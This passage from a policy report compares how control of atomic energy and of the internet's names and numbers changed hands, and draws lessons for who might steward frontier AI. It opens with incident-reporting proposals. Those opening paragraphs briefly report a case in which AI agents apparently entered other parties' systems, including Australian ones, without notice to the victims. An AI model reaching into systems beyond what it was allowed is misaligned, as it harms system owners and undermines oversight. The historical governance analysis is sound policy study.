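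Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, worries that companies will hide problems if they expect a report to bring punishment or an unnecessary shutdown. His concern is fair, and the Australian case shows how easy it might be to hide a problem. The American aviation regulator partly addresses this by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days. An AI law could similarly be lenient with developers who report promptly and reserve its heaviest fines for those who conceal an incident.

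Inspecting another country's laboratories usually requires its consent, and the US-China channel depends on both governments sharing what they know. Congress or California could get foreign victims warned without that consent or cooperation, by requiring developers to notify anyone whose systems their agents have entered, in any country, within a few days of finding out. Under such a law, Australia would have heard from OpenAI within days of the discovery in August.

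## How control of atomic energy and the internet changed hands

The first steward of AI may not be the best one in the long term. Someone could accept a defence agency or a national government for now because it can start quickly, and expect a civilian or international body to take over later. That plan works only if somebody can persuade or force the first steward to give up control.

The United States has had to decide who should control two technologies that its military paid for. In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, while the UN tried and failed to put it under international control. The Defense Department gave up control of the internet's system of names and addresses more quietly in 1998, and a private non-profit organisation took full charge of it in 2016.

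### From the army to a civilian commission

The US Army built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. By the end of the war the district had secret plants in Tennessee and Washington state and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Congress then had to decide who should run them in peacetime.

President Harry Truman first backed the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have created a powerful commission on which serving officers could sit. Many Manhattan Project scientists opposed it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that they had put up with military control during the war but wanted to exchange ideas freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for security breaches, ten years in prison and a $100,000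 fine. The scientists lobbied in Washington, a senator held up the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945. Truman (1946), in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians". He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb. Groves objected to the bill's weak security, its small role for the military and its plan to put the bombs in civilian custody, but Congress passed it and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

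Under the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent. He also had to transfer to them all the government's atomic property, including its factories, patents and bombs. The commission took over at the start of 1947. Nobody else could own fissionable material, or a plant that could make enough of it for a bomb, and the government had to compensate anyone who lost property.

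The army kept much influence. A military committee could object to the commission's decisions on weapons, and if the secretary of war or the navy agreed, the president decided. A military officer had to run the weapons division. The president could order the commission to give bombs to the armed forces, and later presidents did. By the time Dwight Eisenhower left office in 1961, the armed forces held most of the finished weapons.

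The scientists who had opposed the May-Johnson bill got civilian control but not much freedom. Anyone who revealed atomic secrets in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death, harsher than the ten-year sentence that had angered them. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see secret data. The commission also could not share industrial know-how with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and in January 1947 the British government decided to build its own.

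The Act changed who was responsible for atomic energy more than it changed the technology's purpose. Much of the commission's early work was making bombs. It also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split up the commission in 1974. A civilian steward of AI could be just as secretive and devoted to military work.

### A plan for international ownership

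While Congress argued over the bills, American officials were preparing to offer the technology to the world with conditions attached. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission (separate from the American one) to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

The American proposal began with five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority; Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos; and three industrial executives. People usually call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee supervised them. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they had disagreed at first but agreed on the essentials of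 a plan after a month.

The consultants thought that a plan in which countries promised not to build bombs and let inspectors check would fail, because the early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are identical. An inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners meant to do next.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere, from uranium supplies to the plants that made fissionable material. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. Any uranium plant that the Authority did not own would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was for. This went much further than the later IAEA, which inspects plants that countries own.

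A government could still seize one of the Authority's plants. But the consultants estimated that the government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond. They also wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no country could gain too much by seizing the ones on its territory.

The United States would give up its monopoly in stages. It would first disclose enough science for other governments to judge the plan, and would explain how to build a bomb only near the end. Acheson's committee pointed out that the country would not have to stop making bombs as soon as the Authority opened. Atomic Archive's version of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds that most of the important plants would remain on American soil during the transition, so the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.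 This was reassuring for Americans, but Soviet officials could also see the advantage it gave the United States.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch accepted most of it but objected that it had no punishments. His speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, including any country that had a bomb, kept material for one, seized a plant, obstructed the Authority or ran a dangerous project without a licence. Because the UN Security Council was responsible for penalties, Baruch also insisted that no permanent member should be able to veto them.

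In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this change. They thought penalties were unworkable in the political conditions of the time and that absolute security was impossible. Baruch replied that a plan without penalties was only a warning device, and might give as little as three months' notice. Eisenhower, then a general, doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, but Truman sided with Baruch. The United States had itself insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, because it didn't want others to send its forces to war without its consent.

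Baruch had identified a real weakness. Decades later, the Security Council could not stop North Korea from getting the bomb, even after inspectors had caught it cheating. But abolishing the veto would have done little about a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, because punishing either would probably have meant a world war. Time magazine reported that UN delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic".

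### The Soviet answer and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week, countries would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six. They would wait until the ban was in force to discuss how to check compliance.

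Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so Gromyko was asking it to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its uranium first, while the United States still had its bombs. Both governments could call their own plan fair, but each plan required the other country to take the first big risk.

Gromyko left a little room for compromise. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko accepted majority voting for the inspectors' routine decisions. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who thought the Americans should have explored this offer. Bechhoefer believed the argument over the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan without arguing about inspections.

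The UN commission adopted Baruch's version on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and got no further. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The test came only three years after Baruch's speech, whereas American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need had ranged from 5 to 25 years.

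Baruch's stubbornness was probably not the main reason the talks failed. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

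The Americans had their own reasons to keep the bomb. The army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, and its atomic weapons made up for the Soviet Union's much larger forces in Europe. The US military tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, just after the talks had begun, which probably made agreement harder.

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested that the United States instead make a direct offer to the Soviet Union. He warned against negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", as the Department of Energy quotes him. His approach might have reduced Soviet suspicion, but it is hard to believe that Stalin would have let foreigners own Soviet uranium.

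### Why Congress succeeded and the UN failed

Congress could pass a law despite Groves's objections, and the president could order him to hand over the plants. The army could not leave the United States and start its own atomic programme. It also had less to fear from losing control, since the president could still supply it with bombs and the transfer did not strengthen any foreign rival.

The UN could not make the United States or the Soviet Union stop building atomic bombs, and each government thought that giving up its bombs first could put its survival at risk.

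Congress had even prepared for an international handover. Under the 1946 Act, any later atomic treaty would override conflicting parts of the Act, and the civilian commission had to follow the treaty's policies as fully as it could. But the clause had no effect without a treaty. A law letting a national AI agency hand its powers to an international one would be just as easy to write, but it could also have no effect without a treaty.

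### DARPA's network and Jon Postel's list

The internet left military control with far less argument than atomic energy did. In 1969 DARPA, then called ARPA, connected its first computers so that the researchers it funded could share machines and programs. The network, ARPANET, was unclassified, and its engineers published their technical rules for anyone to use. DARPA did not particularly want to run the network and offered it in the early 1970s to the telephone company AT&T, which was not interested. In 1975 another part of the Defense Department took over its operation.

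In 1983 the armed forces moved their own traffic to a separate network. The National Science Foundation then built a larger civilian one, and by 1995 companies were carrying internet traffic. Because civilians had built most of the internet, no president had to transfer it from military control.

One small part of the internet still needed central control. Every computer directly reachable on the internet needs its own number, and a name such as example.com has to lead to the right number. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, began keeping the list of assigned numbers in the early 1970s as a student in Los Angeles. He later did the work at the University of Southern California under a contract with DARPA. The job, done largely by Postel and a few colleagues, came to be known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

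The most sensitive item was the root zone file, which lists the top-level domains, such as .com for companies and .fr for France, and where computers can find them. If someone removed .fr from the file, websites and email addresses ending in .fr would gradually stop working for most of the world.

In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the computers that distribute this file to copy it from IANA instead of from Network Solutions, the company that maintained it under a government contract. All eight did. The White House objected, and Postel reversed the change within about a week, saying it had been a test. He had no legal right to give the operators orders. They complied because they trusted his judgement, so for a few days one engineer had more practical authority over much of the system than the US government did.

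### ICANN and the attempts to involve the UN

The Clinton administration wanted a more formal arrangement. In 1998 the Commerce Department took over supervision of the lists from DARPA and supported a new California-based non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to manage them. The department kept the right to approve changes to the root zone file. It intended to give this up by September 2000, but kept it until 2016.

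Other governments objected to one country having this power. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, several countries, including China, Brazil and Iran, wanted governments to take over the supervision jointly. The EU also proposed a larger role for governments. The United States refused. The summit created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion that cannot make binding decisions, much like the UN's present Global Dialogue on AI.

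Governments tried again in December 2012, when the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) held a conference in Dubai to revise an old treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that all governments should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal after strong opposition. The final treaty mostly left the internet out, but a non-binding resolution attached to it supported a larger role for the ITU. Eighty-nine states signed at the conference and 55, including the United States and Britain, did not.

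Even by a unanimous vote, the other countries could not have transferred control of the internet's lists of names and addresses. ICANN managed the lists under a contract with the US government, and network operators around the world used them by choice.

### The stewardship transition

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. This made American supervision of ICANN harder to defend. On 14 March 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that supervised ICANN, offered to give up its role. NTIA asked ICANN to plan the handover with everyone involved, including companies, engineers, governments and internet users.

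The plan had to have broad support, keep the system secure and the internet open, and satisfy the people who relied on the lists. NTIA also would not accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution" (quoted in Weinstein, *NTIA Announces Intent to Transition Key Internet Domain Name Functions*). The United States was offering to give up its role as long as no other government or group of governments took over.

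CircleID (2014) reports that the head of the ITU, which might have taken over if the UN had won the argument, welcomed the announcement. It also quotes Milton Mueller, a specialist in internet governance, who warned that ICANN wanted to become stronger and more autonomous, and that others would have to keep it in check. The civil society coalition Best Bits also supported the change, noting that the American role had not been very "hands-on" but had still worried people for more than a decade.

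The participants took two years to write the plan. Representatives of domain businesses, address registries, users and governments gained the joint power to block ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Governments could advise ICANN but not give it orders. If ICANN managed the lists badly, the organisations that depended on them could move the work elsewhere. Mueller had asked for checks like these, and nobody had held comparable power over Postel.

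Some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN. Donald Trump's presidential campaign also opposed the plan, which officials called the "IANA stewardship transition". Four states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it. The government's contract expired at the end of September 2016, and internet users noticed no difference.

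This handover was much easier than the one Baruch had attempted. A common list of addresses gives no country a weapon, and it is useful only because everyone relies on it. A government that wrote its own list would risk cutting its people off from the rest of the internet. The US government also gave up less than its critics feared, because ICANN is still subject to Californian law and American courts. Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, still ran the profitable .com domain.

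### The two cases and AI

The table compares the handovers with the position of frontier AI in late 2026.

| | Atomic energy in the United States | Atomic energy at the UN | Internet names and numbers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Soldiers and civilians under one government | Two military powers | Governments that all needed one working system | Competing companies; the United States and China |
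| Secrecy | Strict before and after | Disclosure in stages | Public lists and technical rules | Leading models and methods mostly secret |
| Private ownership | Barred for bomb material | Little | Companies kept their networks and domain businesses | Companies own the leading models |
| Cost of leaving | The army could not leave | Low for a country able to build a bomb | High, with a risk of being cut off | Low for the two leading countries |
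| Who set the terms | Congress and the president | The United States, but the Soviet Union refused | The United States, with ICANN's participants filling in the details | Nobody yet |

AI development involves the same rivalry and secrecy as the failed negotiations, and the leading countries could leave an agreement just as easily. AI differs from both atomic energy and the internet in who owns it. In 1946 Congress was mostly deciding which part of the government should run factories that the government already owned. A similar law for AI would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world, and the American Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. The 1946 Act shows that Congress can forbid private ownership of something it considers dangerous enough. But Congress passed it before there was a nuclear industry to object, and in 1954 it let companies own reactors.

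AI models are also easy to copy. When the army handed over its plutonium, it kept none, but a company could give a public agency a model's weights and keep a copy. A real handover would therefore have to cover chips, staff and the right to train and use models. Ownership of the kind Lilienthal proposed looks less promising for models than for the data centres used to train them.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences between the two technologies that they mention most include the leading role of private companies in AI, the speed of progress, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between armed states,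 cautionary examples of plans that failed and evidence that serious officials once considered very ambitious proposals.

This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz's method made a favourable result more likely. The review included only works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and excluded those that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. People who think the comparison is a waste of time would seldom write a work that qualified. The uses Hatz describes also help people think about institutions more than they help them choose one.

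Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept as fair a plan that locks in one country's lead. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because it came after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other's weapons. Trump says that the United States is at least a year ahead of China in AI. If he is right, Beijing could see an agency designed in Washington today much as Moscow saw Baruch's Authority.

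Hiroshima convinced nearly everyone that atomic energy needed international control, but the Americans and the Soviets could not agree on who should disarm first. The AI incidents of 2026 were tiny by comparison. A worse one might bring governments together to negotiate, as some people expect, but nuclear history gives little reason to think that they would agree on terms.

The internet's best lesson for AI is about systems that work better when everyone uses the same one, such as common categories for AI incidents or a shared format for test results. An organisation like ICANN could probably look after these. ICANN is a poor model for controlling dangerous AI systems, because it has no general power to decide what people put on the internet. Countries also don't all need the same AI model in the way they need the same list of internet addresses.

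### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of defence research agencies can point out that DARPA created a valuable network and gave it up, so a technology that starts under military control can later leave it. But the armed forces had their own network by 1983 and lost nothing important when civilians took over the rest. Groves fought much harder to keep the bomb under military control, and an army that relied on AI for its weapons would probably do the same.

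The 1946 Act is a good precedent for people who favour national governments. Within a year of the war's end, an elected legislature took control of a powerful technology from the army, over the objections of the general in charge. But foreigners gained nothing from the Act, and even a close ally lost access to the technology.

Advocates of the UN or a new agency can fairly reply that the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence against an agency with a smaller job, because the plan would have given one organisation ownership of a whole industry. The IAEA opened 11 years later because governments had agreed on something more modest. The failed attempts at Tunis and Dubai are more discouraging for the UN, since they show how little a large group of countries can do when another country already has control and doesn't want to share it.

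Those who prefer companies and multistakeholder bodies can cite ICANN as proof that an organisation outside government can run something the whole world depends on. However, ICANN spent 18 years under a government department that could have given the work to someone else, and AI companies that write their own safety rules have had no similar period of supervision.

Two cases are too few to show which conditions a handover needs. The internet lists were public, had little military value and were useful to every country, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most. It is also impossible to know whether Stimson's approach would have succeeded in 1946 where Baruch's failed. Both technologies began in the United States, so they provide little evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to a request to give up control of AI.

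The two cases give some reason to settle the terms of a handover early. Lilienthal's consultants left the timing of the American concessions to later negotiations, which never settled it. The Commerce Department had a target date for leaving ICANN but faced no consequences when it missed the date. A legislature that wanted a temporary steward for AI could give it powers that expire on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew them. The burden would then be on the steward to justify keeping control.
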